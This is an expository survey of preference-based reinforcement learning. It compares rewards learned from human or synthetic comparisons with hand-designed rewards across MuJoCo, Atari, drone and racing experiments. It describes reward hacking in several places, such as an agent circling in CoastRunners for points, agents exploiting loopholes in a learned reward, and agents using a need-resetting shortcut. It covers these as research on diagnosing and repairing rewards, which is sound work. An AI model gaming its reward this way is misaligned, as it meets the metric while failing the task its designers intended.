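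#### Repairing a reward

Comparisons can also correct a hand-designed reward where an agent exploits it. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train an agent on the current reward, then ask a labeller to compare its runs with those of a reference policy, such as one already in use. If the agent has found a loophole, the labeller sees runs that exploit it. A network then learns a correction to add to the reward, and the process repeats.

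Suppose the reward gives an exploit 10 points and the reference run 4, and the labeller prefers the reference run. A correction could raise the reference run to 12, but the exploit would still score higher than an ordinary good run with 5 points. Lowering the exploit to 2 puts it below both. The training loss therefore favours lowering the reward of the rejected run, and it discourages any correction where the original reward already ranks the runs as the labeller does. Both effects weaken over the rounds, in case the original reward is wrong in other ways.

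On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, this method matched or outperformed both learning a reward from scratch and other ways of correcting an existing reward, and it needed substantially fewer comparisons. The labels were synthetic. The method also requires a reference policy and an initial reward that is mostly right.

### Diagnosing a failure

The checks below apply to any learned reward, although most of the evidence for the remedies comes from synthetic labels.

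| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward rises while behaviour gets worse | The agent is exploiting an error in the reward model | Watch the clips with the highest predicted reward | Label those clips and continue online feedback |
| The agent avoids failure but never completes the task | The labels cover only early behaviour | Look for successful clips among the labelled pairs | Collect labels throughout training, with demonstrations if success is rare |
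| The original agent does well but fresh agents fail | Most labelled clips show skilled behaviour, or the model overrates places the original agent avoided | Train several fresh agents on the frozen reward | Label clips from every stage of training and average several reward networks |
| Test accuracy is high but the policy is bad, and the learned reward prefers it to a known good policy | Causal confusion | Use saliency maps to see which inputs raise the reward | Remove irrelevant inputs, add missing ones, and label runs that separate the real cause from what accompanies it |
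| The policy is bad, and the learned reward prefers a known good policy | The learning algorithm has failed to maximise the reward | Train on the benchmark reward with the same algorithm, if there is one | Adjust the algorithm or train for longer |
| The reward model fits old answers but predicts new ones badly | Overfitting to early labels | Test each network on new answers before training on them | Reset the networks that do poorly |
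| Paired clips look alike and ties become common | The agent's behaviour has lost its variety | Compare the states visited in recent runs | Train several policies with a bonus for being different, or reward visits to promising but unfamiliar states |

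## How close do learned rewards come to the benchmark reward?

On standard simulated robots, agents trained on several hundred comparisons have scored nearly as well as agents trained on the benchmark reward. Results vary much more on Atari games, where scores in one evaluation ranged from 4% to 122% of the benchmark-trained agent's score.

Most of these experiments use the benchmark reward both to generate a synthetic labeller's answers to the comparisons and to score the trained agent. A high score therefore shows that the comparisons conveyed the benchmark reward to the agent, but not that the benchmark was a good reward. For example, a Half-Cheetah that slid along on its back could still get a high score.

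A low score can have several causes. With synthetic labels, Ibarz and colleagues list two: the reward model didn't fit the labels, or the agent failed to maximise the learned reward. With human labels, there are two more possible causes. Labellers may make mistakes, or they may want something other than what the benchmark rewards. In that last case, the agent may score low even though it is doing exactly what the labellers asked.

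### Eight robot tasks

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared learned and benchmark rewards on eight MuJoCo tasks. Five involved moving a robot (Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Half-Cheetah or the four-legged Ant), one involved reaching for a target with an arm, and two involved balancing pendulums. For each task, they trained agents on 700 human labels, on 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels, and on the benchmark reward itself.

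With 700 labels, agents trained on learned rewards nearly matched those trained on the benchmark reward on all eight tasks. Their average performance was comparable, but their training was less stable and varied more. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than the benchmark-trained agents. Human labels were typically only slightly less effective than synthetic ones. They ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient, depending on the task, except on Ant, where they were clearly better.

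These rewards are fairly easy to recover. Each is a polynomial of degree at most two in the reward network's inputs, and Christiano and colleagues say a simpler model would have been enough for these tasks alone. In an Atari game, the network instead has to detect scoring events from the pixels.

The human results are also less certain than the synthetic ones. Each comes from a single training run, while the other curves average five. One of the researchers labelled the clips for Half-Cheetah and the reaching arm because time was short. Contractors who didn't know the environments labelled the clips for the other six tasks. On Hopper, one contractor departed from the labelling schedule, which made the agent's progress irregular.

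The contractors also had written instructions that partly specified what to reward. On Hopper, they were to prefer the robot whose centre moved further to the right, using height as a tiebreaker. For the reaching arm, they were to prefer a clip in which the arm stayed at a medium distance from the target over one in which it was partly near and partly far. The experiment therefore shows that people can apply a stated goal consistently enough to train a robot, but not what they would have preferred without the instructions.

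### Seven Atari games

The same study used 5,500 human labels for each of seven Atari games. Contractors first played the game themselves for five minutes, because short clips make little sense to someone who has never played. The table shows how agents trained on synthetic labels compared with agents trained on the game score:

| Game | Result with synthetic labels |
|---|---|
| Beamrider | Equal or close, even with 3,300 labels |
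| Pong | Equal or close, even with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest | Close in the end, but slower to learn |
| Qbert | Close in the end, but slower to learn |
| Space Invaders | Never equal, though the agent often passed the first level |
| Breakout | Never equal, with a score of 20, or 50 with enough labels |
| Enduro | Poor, as it was for the agent trained on the score |

On most games, human labels did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse. The 5,500 human labels often worked about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. The two exceptions were Qbert, where the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level, and Enduro, where it outperformed the agent trained on the score.

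Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels may have done worse because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other when labelling the same run, or labelled at an uneven rate. Training took about a day, so a burst of labels within one hour covers only one stage of the agent's skill. Better scheduling could fix that even if the labels were no more accurate. Each human result comes from a single run, while the others average three, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

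### Nine games with demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues (2018) directly compared the scores of two sets of agents that learned from an expert's demonstrations with the same type of Q-learning algorithm. One set trained on the game score, and the other on a reward learned from 6,800 synthetic labels plus the automatic labels that rank the expert's clips above the agent's. The last column gives the expert's average score.

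| Game | Learned reward | Game score as reward | Learned as a share of game score | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 79% | 16,204 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 27% | 38 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 62% | 641 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 33% | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 65% | 33,220 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | – | −8 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 122% | 72,415 |
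| Qbert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 64% | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 4% | 74,374 |

The agent trained on the learned reward scored higher than the benchmark-trained agent in Pong and Private Eye, and reached between 62% and 79% of that agent's score in four other games. It did much worse in Breakout, Hero and Seaquest. Pong has no percentage because its scores can be negative.

A high percentage doesn't necessarily mean that the agent played well. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent trained on the learned reward scored 65% as much as the agent trained on the game score, but only 9% as much as the expert. In Private Eye, it beat the agent trained on the game score, but both scored well below the expert.

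A reward model's fit to its labels was a poor predictor of these scores. Ibarz and colleagues compared each model's loss with the lowest loss possible, which depends on how many of the labels are ties. In Breakout the loss was close to this minimum, yet the agent reached only 27% of the other agent's score. In Enduro the loss was more than four times the minimum, and the agent reached 62%. Enduro awards points continuously according to speed, so two almost identical clips can differ by a point, and the synthetic labeller still labels one as better. The reward model couldn't predict those labels, but it learned the events that matter most, such as crashes.

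#### Why Seaquest failed

None of the agents trained on learned rewards figured out how to surface the submarine in Seaquest. One cause, described in the last section, was that a small penalty had replaced the end of the game. An agent that stayed underwater could gain more reward by shooting enemies than it lost to the penalty.

The other cause is that comparisons give little information about the size of a reward. If bringing the divers to the surface is worth as much as shooting 50 enemies and takes as long as shooting five, an agent trained on the game score should make the trip. A labeller will prefer a clip of the divers reaching the surface to a clip with one enemy hit, but that preference also fits a reward model that gives the divers only twice the reward of one enemy. A 1.7-second clip has room for only a few hits, so the labelled pairs may never show that the divers are worth far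 more. An agent trained on that reward model would get more reward by staying down and shooting five enemies.

Restoring the end of the game would remove the first cause but not the second, and it would also give the agent a hint about the task that doesn't come from the labels.

#### Is the comparison fair?

Ibarz and colleagues warn that the table compares agents that received different amounts of feedback. The agent trained on the game score receives a reward at every step. The 6,800 labels cover at most 340,000 steps of the other agent's experience, which is less than 1% of its 50 million. They argue that a fair comparison would give the score-trained agent the score on only 1% of its steps. They report that this leads to very poor performance but give no figures.

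Their argument is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much an agent can learn from a fixed amount of information. Even then, an agent that sees few rewards could fit a reward model to them and use it to rate the remaining steps, much as Christiano and colleagues did with the exact reward totals of clips.

The original table is more relevant to someone deciding whether to write a reward or learn one. Once written, a formula can rate every step with almost no extra effort, so there is no reason to withhold its ratings from the agent 99% of the time.

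### How a learned reward can beat its source

On the robot tasks, a reward learned entirely from 1,400 benchmark labels trained a better agent than the benchmark reward itself. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be better shaped, because it gives points for any behaviour that typically comes before high reward.

A racing game might reward the agent only when it passes another car. If passing takes five correct moves in a row, and an untrained agent makes each one with a probability of one third, it will pass a car in one attempt out of 243 on average. The other 242 get no reward, so the agent can't learn from the ones that came close. A reward model trained on human comparisons learns to reward the moves just before a pass too, because they appear mostly in clips that the labeller preferred. The agent then gets some reward for its first correct move, which it makes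 in one attempt out of three. Passing cars is still the best policy, but the agent can find it much more easily.

Early rewards can also create a loophole, since an agent rewarded for getting close to a car may stay close and never pass it. They are therefore safer while someone is still comparing clips.

#### Ant and Enduro

People can also supply useful signals that the benchmark reward lacks. On the Ant task, the instructions made standing upright the first priority. If neither robot stood upright, the one with the higher centre was better, and speed mattered only when the robots were equally upright. Agents trained on these human labels significantly outperformed those trained on synthetic labels.

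The benchmark reward for Ant already contained a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful than the instructions given to the people making comparisons. One possible reason is that the benchmark adds this bonus to the reward for speed, so a robot that stumbles forward quickly can get a higher reward than one that moves slowly and stays upright. Under the instructions, speed could never outweigh posture. The researchers who wrote the instructions came up with this rule, so Ant is better evidence that people making comparisons can apply a good rule than that they can invent one.

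In Enduro, labellers were told to favour passing cars and not being passed. In practice they tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, which the score doesn't do. This helped the agent do better than one trained on the score with the same algorithm. Human shaping can also do harm, as it did in Montezuma's Revenge, where labellers penalised deaths even though the score doesn't.

### The effect of the learning algorithm

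The Enduro agent could have done well without human help. Christiano and colleagues had used a policy-gradient algorithm called A3C, which rarely passes cars by random exploration. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning and synthetic labels, without demonstrations, and compared their scores with the 2017 results:

| Game | Q-learning, 6,800 labels | Q-learning, 3,400 labels | A3C, 5,500 labels | A3C, 3,300 labels |
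|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Qbert | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

Changing the algorithm raised the Enduro score from 0 to between 1,400 and 1,600, and lowered the Beamrider score by more than half. In both games, this affected the score far more than doubling the number of labels did. The labels in Enduro were good enough, but the A3C agent explored badly, so the A3C results alone would understate what an agent can learn from comparisons in that game.

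The baseline also depends on the algorithm. With 5,500 synthetic labels, the 2017 agent scored about 1,200 on Seaquest, which Christiano and colleagues counted among the games where learned rewards eventually came near the benchmark. The same score would be about 10% of the 12,400 benchmark score in the 2018 comparison. A percentage of the benchmark therefore means little unless the agents trained on the learned and benchmark rewards use the same algorithm and the same version of the game.

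More labels did not reliably help. With Q-learning, scores on Beamrider and Qbert were lower with 6,800 labels than with 3,400. Which behaviour the labels cover can matter more than how many there are. *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models trained on a fixed set of comparisons were reliable on familiar behaviour but less reliable on new behaviour that the policy tried. Errors on behaviour close to the current policy do the most direct damage because they misguide its next update. The paper's method therefore explores more of this behaviour and requests labels for a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar clips.

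Results on the reaching arm are consistent with this. Christiano and colleagues nearly matched the benchmark with 700 comparisons collected during training. Tien and colleagues used more than 70 times as many for a similar arm, but all of them came from a fixed set of runs, and the resulting policy usually failed. The experiments differed in other ways, but the larger number of comparisons did not make up for their narrower coverage.

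### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies use better learning algorithms, and many have moved to the DeepMind Control Suite and Meta-World, but most still use synthetic labels. They also tend to compare preference-based methods with one another, so fewer of their results show how close a learned reward comes to the benchmark reward's performance. The study of acrobatic quadrotor flight does make this comparison, and its learned reward reached 88.4% of the performance of a hand-designed one.

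*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a direct comparison on the older MuJoCo tasks. Its method, DFA, turns the benchmark reward into synthetic comparisons and learns from those. On Walker, Hopper, Swimmer and Humanoid, DFA matched or exceeded soft actor-critic trained on the numerical reward, over five training runs of ten million steps each. DFA's progress was also smoother, which the paper attributes to the comparisons filtering out noise. Lowering the learning rate made soft actor-critic steadier too, but reduced its returns.

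This supports the idea that comparisons can be easier to learn from than the reward that generated them, but it isn't evidence that a person could supply enough comparisons. DFA generates 256 new pairs at every update, so three updates use more labels than Christiano and colleagues collected from people for a whole robot task.

Success rates on Meta-World can't exceed 100%, so on an easy task a learned reward can match the benchmark reward's final result but can't beat it. *Residual Reward Models* compares methods on four Meta-World tasks and two from the DeepMind Control Suite, using synthetic labels and ten runs per method. On each Meta-World task, it takes its measurements when some method without access to the true reward first reaches 100% success in eight of its ten runs. Learned rewards can therefore fully solve these tasks in most runs, and the remaining question is how quickly. The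 paper's own method starts with a rough reward based on prior knowledge, so it doesn't learn from comparisons alone.

The paper reports the average of the middle half of the runs. Recent work often uses this measure because a few extreme runs can distort an ordinary average. But a method could fail completely in two of its ten runs and still get a perfect score. Those failures matter to someone who can collect only one set of human labels and do only one training run.

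In their Meta-World experiments, Ni and colleagues also include soft actor-critic trained on the benchmark reward, and treat its performance as the upper limit for their method, SENIOR. That is a sensible reference point, but the results on Ant and Enduro show that agents trained on learned rewards can outperform those trained on the benchmark reward.

#### Scores without a benchmark-trained agent

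Even detailed scores are hard to interpret without such an agent for comparison. Nabail and colleagues tested their planning method, UBP2, on ten Meta-World tasks, using synthetic labels and 5 to 15 runs per task. Its success rate averaged 76.1%, compared with 60.8% to 62.6% for three other preference-based methods. These figures are averaged over all of training, so they reflect learning speed as well as final skill. An agent that failed for the first 240,000 of its one million steps and succeeded every time after that would score 76%.

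Results for individual tasks ranged from 97.8% for closing a door to 29.9% for using a hammer. The door result is so close to the maximum that a better reward could hardly improve it. The low hammer result could come from a bad learned reward, or the task may be hard to learn under any reward. Training an agent on the benchmark reward with the same planner would help distinguish between these explanations.

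UBP2's variants again show how much the results depend on the agent. All of them learned from comparisons answered using the benchmark reward. A version without the uncertainty bonuses or the new way of choosing pairs averaged 62.6%, about the same as the two older methods. Restoring only the bonuses raised the average to 69.3%, and restoring both raised it to 76.1%.

Taranovic and colleagues compared their offline method, PAWS, with other preference-based methods on four walking and running robots and on Meta-World. With 500 synthetic labels and ten runs, the better version of PAWS averaged a return of 1,483 on Half-Cheetah, compared with 1,085 for imitating all the recorded behaviour. In a standard episode of 1,000 steps, a return of 1,483 means a speed of roughly 1.5 to 2 metres per second, depending on how much torque the robot uses. This is far below the 5 metres per second in the example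 at the start. Since PAWS can only imitate recorded actions, the recordings may have limited the robot's speed, rather than the labels.

Recordings can also distort comparisons between human and synthetic labels. In the small test with ten people, PAWS opened a door in 86% of attempts after training on 50 human labels, compared with 65% for the same version trained on 50 synthetic labels. For pressing a button, the success rate was 56% with human labels and 82% with synthetic ones. From these figures alone, people would seem to be much better than the program at judging doors and much worse at judging buttons.

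But plain imitation, which ignores the labels, changed in the same direction. It went from 48% to 74% on the door and from 69% to 45% on the button. The gain over imitation is a better measure of what the labels contributed:

| Task | Gain with 50 synthetic labels | Gain with 50 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a door | 17 points | 12 points |
| Pressing a button | 13 points | 12 points |

The human labels therefore worked nearly as well as the synthetic ones on both tasks. The uncertainty is large, especially for the door task, where the success rate with synthetic labels had a margin of 15 points either way.

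## When do learned rewards serve people better than hand-designed ones?

People have most reason to learn a reward when nobody has written a good one by hand. Learned rewards should then be judged by whether people get the behaviour they wanted, which is harder to measure than performance against the benchmark rewards in the last section. Few experiments have tried to measure it.

### Behaviours with no benchmark reward

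Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to teach three behaviours that had no benchmark reward, with the same settings as in their other experiments:

| Behaviour | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper does backflips | 900, in under an hour | Flips consistently, lands upright and repeats |
| Half-Cheetah uses one leg | 800, in under an hour | Moves forward while standing on one leg |
| The Enduro car keeps level with traffic | About 1,300, over 4 million frames | Stays almost exactly level for much of the episode, but changes of background confuse it |

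In Enduro, an agent learned from human comparisons to stay beside other cars. The game's own score discourages this because it rewards speed and overtaking.

In a rough comparison on the backflip, OpenAI's handwritten reward formula, described at the start, took longer to produce than the learned one and gave a less elegant flip. A person watching clips can also take the landing into account without defining it.

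This evidence is limited because the researchers gave all the labels themselves and presented the results as videos, without counting successful flips or using outside judges. They also knew how the algorithm worked, which may have helped them choose useful answers. The experiment still shows that a person who knows what she wants can get it quickly, at least for a behaviour that is easy to recognise in a clip of one or two seconds.

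### An acrobatic drone

The quadrotor study mentioned earlier, *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* by Merk, Geles and colleagues, covers a manoeuvre that someone can write a reward for but that people also judge by eye. A quadrotor is a drone with four rotors. The task was a continuous powerloop, in which the drone flies round and round a vertical circle. The researchers designed this reward by hand:

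reward = 0.5 × speed along the circle − 3 × distance from the circle's plane − penalty for jittery commands

The speed term stops growing above a set maximum. The jitter penalty, which protects the hardware, has weights of 0.008 for rotation commands and 0.0001 for thrust. A drone that drifts half a metre out of the plane loses 1.5 points, which cancels 3 metres per second of speed. The formula has no term for timing or the overall look of the loop.

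The learned reward came from an ensemble of five networks trained on clips of 1.25 seconds. At each step, the networks' predictions have an average and a standard deviation. The method adds these up over the clip, treating the steps as independent, to get an average and a standard deviation for the clip's total reward. It then replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((average of A − average of B) / √(SD of A² + SD of B²))

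Here SD is the standard deviation, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the average totals are 12 and 10, and each has a standard deviation of 1, the predicted preference for A is 92%. With standard deviations of 4, it is only 64%. The more the networks disagree, the closer the prediction is to 50%. An extra term in the loss keeps the average standard deviation near 0.05 per step. Without it, the networks could converge on the same predictions, and the formula would treat those predictions as certain.

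The main test used 1,000 synthetic labels based on the designed reward, and three training runs per method. Scores are also measured by the designed reward:

| Training signal | Best score (average ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Designed reward | 432 ± 191 |
| Older preference-based method | 239 ± 158 |
| The same, with the new preference formula | 281 ± 187 |
| The same, with a bonus for exploring where networks disagree | 154 ± 174 |
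| Full method, which also resets the worst network | 382 ± 81 |

The full method reached 88.4% of the designed reward's score, compared with 55.2% for the older method. With three runs each, the 144-point gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The exploration bonus seems to have lowered the score until the researchers added resets, though the variation is too large to be sure. These scores also don't show whether anyone would prefer the resulting flights.

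#### Labels from a person

One human annotator then replaced the synthetic labeller. The annotator saw 1,064 pairs, labelled 1,000 and answered "I can't tell" for the other 64. Training and labelling together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The annotator also chose which version of the policy to keep, because the researchers assumed no correct reward was available to grade the versions.

The policy flew the powerloop in simulation and then, without further training, on a real 220-gram drone. So did the policies trained on the designed reward, on synthetic labels and with the older method. The real flights therefore show that the human labels were good enough for the task, but not that they produced a better loop.

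A second manoeuvre, a vertical figure of eight, is a stronger argument for learning the reward. The drone learned it from the annotator's preferences alone, and the real drone flew it. Nobody wrote a reward for it or changed the training settings.

#### What 60.7% agreement means

The annotator picked a winner in 924 of the powerloop pairs, and the designed reward scored that winner higher in 561 of them, or 60.7%. Chance agreement would be about 50%. Merk and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the designed reward, not to poor labels. They say the reward misses qualities such as smoothness, timing and visual impression.

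They may be right, but the figure has other possible explanations. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the typical gap between clips is 0.43 points, a person who wants exactly what the formula measures will still agree with it only 60.7% of the time. The method also selected some pairs because its networks' predictions differed, and these were probably harder to judge than random pairs. The researchers don't report showing the annotator any pairs twice, which would have helped to measure this. People in the DAPPER experiment did better even on the closest pairs they were willing to judge, though their question, about posture, was simpler.

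The annotator also chose the first clip in 519 of the 924 pairs, or 56%. If the clips were in random order, that is more than chance would explain, and the annotator may have had a habit of picking the first one.

Merk and colleagues also point out that a loop can look better or worse depending on the camera angle, and that a viewer can't see thrust commands, rotation speeds or energy use. The designed reward penalises jittery commands, so some of the disagreement may come from things the annotator couldn't judge.

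One annotator's comparisons also cannot show whether the designed reward conflicts with what people in general want or only with that person's taste. Several people could test this directly by comparing flights from the two policies without knowing which was which.

### How hand-designed rewards go wrong

The standard example of a bad hand-designed reward is the score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which OpenAI used to train an agent in 2016. Players score by hitting targets along the course, not by finishing the race. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, which scored more than completing the course.

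In such cases, the designer has often misjudged how small rewards add up. Suppose finishing a race is worth 500 points, and a circle past three targets takes four seconds and earns 30. Finishing looks far more valuable, but after 17 circles, or 68 seconds, the boat has earned more by circling. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that this kind of mistake causes many cases of reward hacking. They also give a traffic-control example, in which rewarding average speed could lead vehicles to block motorway on-ramps.

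Learning from human comparisons would not necessarily have stopped the boat from circling. In a two-second clip, a boat hitting targets seems to be playing well. A labeller would need to care about progress along the course and see clips that show the boat circling without making progress.

#### Trial and error

Designers usually find such problems by training an agent, watching it and changing the reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that the researchers behind eight driving publications all described adjusting a linear reward by trial and error until the agent drove satisfactorily. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

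Booth and colleagues then tested how well it works in a small game called Hungry-Thirsty. The agent moves around a 4-by-4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The goal is to avoid hunger on as many of the 200 steps as possible. A reward for this game consists of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

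Thirty experts each chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward to train the best agent they could. Of these experts, 53% chose a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended.

Booth and colleagues found that experts tended to rate how good each situation was compared with the others, while the agent maximises the total over time. For example, an expert might assign −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 to being only hungry, and 1 to being neither. This ranking looks sensible. But suppose the food and water are six moves apart, and the agent eats for ten steps on average before it gets thirsty:

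| Part of the cycle | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eating | 10 | 10 |
| Walking to the water, hungry and thirsty | 6 | −6 |
| Drinking | 1 | 0.5 |
| Walking back, only hungry | 6 | 3 |
| Whole cycle | 23 | 7.5 |

The cycle earns about 0.33 points per step, and less if thirst returns on the way back. An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.5 per step without ever eating.

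Trial and error can also produce a reward that works only with the algorithm used to test it. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit if it beats an alternative in one learning set-up but does worse across a wider range of set-ups. By this definition, 68% of the experts overfitted their rewards. In separate experiments, the researchers took rewards for the game from a set of 5,196 and ranked them by how well the resulting agents avoided hunger. When they changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm, the new ranking was largely unrelated to the old one.

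A reward may also fail when the environment changes. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes agents that earned a hand-designed reward for satisfying simulated needs. When they had an easy action that reset those needs, they learned to use it and stopped solving the task, even though solving it would have earned more under the same reward. An automatic search over rewards then replaced the human designer. The reward it selected also failed once the agent could reset its needs without penalty, an option that had not existed during the search.

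These studies show that experts make mistakes even when they only have to set four numbers in a reward, but they don't show that labellers would have done better. A reward fitted to comparisons can also fail when it is used with a new algorithm or a new agent, as happened in the experiments with frozen rewards.

### Preferences as a check on a designed reward

A designer can use preferences to test a handwritten reward before training an agent on it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure for this called the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks some runs, or says which of two is better for some pairs, and the coefficient measures how well the reward agrees:

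coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Their example compares four ways of driving, one of which has an uncertain outcome:

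| Behaviour | Average return | Rank under the reward | Rank for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The four behaviours make six pairs. The reward's ranking matches the person's on five pairs and differs on whether risky driving is better than staying parked, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

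The designer can use this disagreement to correct the reward. With a penalty of 100 points for a crash, risky driving would average −1 and rank below staying parked, and the coefficient would rise to 1. With a penalty of exactly 90 points, the two behaviors would tie under the reward, and the coefficient would be 0.91. Any penalty above 90 gives a coefficient of 1, so the designer can't use these rankings to choose between a penalty of 100 points and one of 10,000.

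The coefficient can be calculated without a benchmark reward. Scaling the reward doesn't change the coefficient. Potential-based shaping doesn't either, as long as the runs in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. The coefficient can also be calculated for the drone result, where the annotator's 561 agreements with the designed reward, 363 disagreements and 76 ties give a value of about 0.21.

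Like any test on recorded behaviour, the coefficient can miss a flaw that doesn't show up in any of the runs. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend ranking runs that differ clearly, and they produced their own by partly training agents on different rewards. In Hungry-Thirsty, coefficients from 12 such runs were highly correlated with those from 1,200.

#### Choosing between rewards

To see whether the coefficient helps designers, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. The participants had video clips of 12 runs and a ranking that supposedly came from a domain expert. Each participant made choices with three levels of help:

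| Information about each reward | Chose the reward that trained better agents | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The reward's numbers only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Numbers and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Numbers, coefficient and a chart of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

When participants had only the numbers to go on, 55% did no better than chance. They also took longer on average, about 11 minutes compared with 6 or 7, but this difference was not statistically significant, and these figures exclude the time an expert would need to rank the runs.

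The expert in this study was a program that ranked runs by time spent without hunger, the same measure used to grade the agents. The coefficient was therefore based on perfect information about the goal. A real expert's ranking would contain mistakes, so the improvement might be smaller.

#### Tuning a reward from scratch

A second study, in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used a real person's preferences and a harder task. The task was Lunar Lander, in which the agent must land a spacecraft between two flags. Its reward has eight features with weights of very different sizes. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of runs. Eleven practitioners then watched 15 of these pairs and adjusted the eight weights until they were satisfied.

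Everyone could see the return that their current weights gave to each run, so they could check pair by pair whether the reward agreed with the expert. Six of them also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final weights, and did the same for weights learned directly from the 148 comparisons:

| Source of the weights | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|
| Lunar Lander's default reward | 100% |
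| Learned from comparisons with a new loss | 70% |
| Tuned by hand with the coefficient | 63% |
| Learned from comparisons with the standard cross-entropy loss | 50% |
| Tuned by hand without the coefficient | 20% |

These averages have standard errors of 12 to 20 percentage points, except for the default reward. The difference between the two hand-tuned groups was barely statistically significant. The group without the coefficient averaged 20% with a standard error of 20 points, which is what we would see if one of its five participants found weights that always worked and the other four found weights that never did.

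In this table, weights learned with the new loss did significantly better than those practitioners tuned by hand without the coefficient, and about as well as those tuned with it. The practitioners had adjusted their weights 44 to 50 times on average. But the default reward, also designed by hand, did better than all of these. The eight features were enough to design a good reward, but most practitioners could not find one in a single session without training agents along the way.

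#### Training on the coefficient

The new loss, called Soft-TAC, trains a reward to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient:

loss = 1 − average of tanh(α × (return of preferred run − return of rejected run))

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, and a larger α makes it steeper, which brings the loss closer to counting agreements. Soft-TAC differs from cross-entropy mainly in how it treats answers that contradict a confident prediction. If the model scores the rejected run 3 points higher, the gradient with respect to the difference in return has a size of 0.95 under cross-entropy but only 0.01 under Soft-TAC with α at 1. Much like the allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues used, Soft-TAC therefore almost ignores likely labelling mistakes, but correct answers also have little effect when the model is confidently wrong.

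Muslimani and colleagues also tested Soft-TAC in Gran Turismo 7, a commercial racing game. For fast driving, they ranked pairs of laps by lap time, which gave 1,429 preferences, and learned only the weight on progress along the track. The other weights stayed as the designers had set them:

| Reward | Weight on progress | Average best lap | Incomplete laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, designed by hand | 1.0 | 276.0 seconds | 5.0 |
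| Learned with cross-entropy | 0.5 | 277.7 seconds | 11.0 |
| Learned with Soft-TAC | 7.0 | 270.7 seconds | 1.2 |

The learned weight improved on a hand-designed reward in a realistic game, across 552 cars. But the labels came from lap times, and a designer could have used those times to test a few larger weights directly. The result is therefore better evidence for automatic tuning than for learning something people can't put into a formula.

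A second experiment tried to produce different driving styles. The researchers ranked runs from aggressive to timid by their collisions, excursions off the track and overtaking attempts, which gave 118 preferences. Soft-TAC used these to learn the weights for overtaking and collisions, both 0.5 in the default reward. For timid driving, it raised the collision penalty to 2.4 and removed the overtaking reward. The resulting agents collided less, left the track less and finished further back than agents trained on the default reward. For aggressive driving, it raised the overtaking weight to 2.7 and almost removed the collision penalty. Those agents hit other cars and left the track more often, but did not attempt significantly more overtaking or finish in better positions. No players or spectators judged whether the driving looked aggressive or timid.

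### Adding a learned reward to a designed one

A designer doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of reward. The designed part can state the task, and a learned part can express how people want the agent to do it:

total reward = task reward + λ × learned reward

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Nayak, Shaik and colleagues used this formula for a simulated off-road robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The task reward already covered progress, collisions and closeness to obstacles. People answered 350 comparisons and ticked reasons for their choices, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness. The reward network learned to predict both the choices and the reasons.

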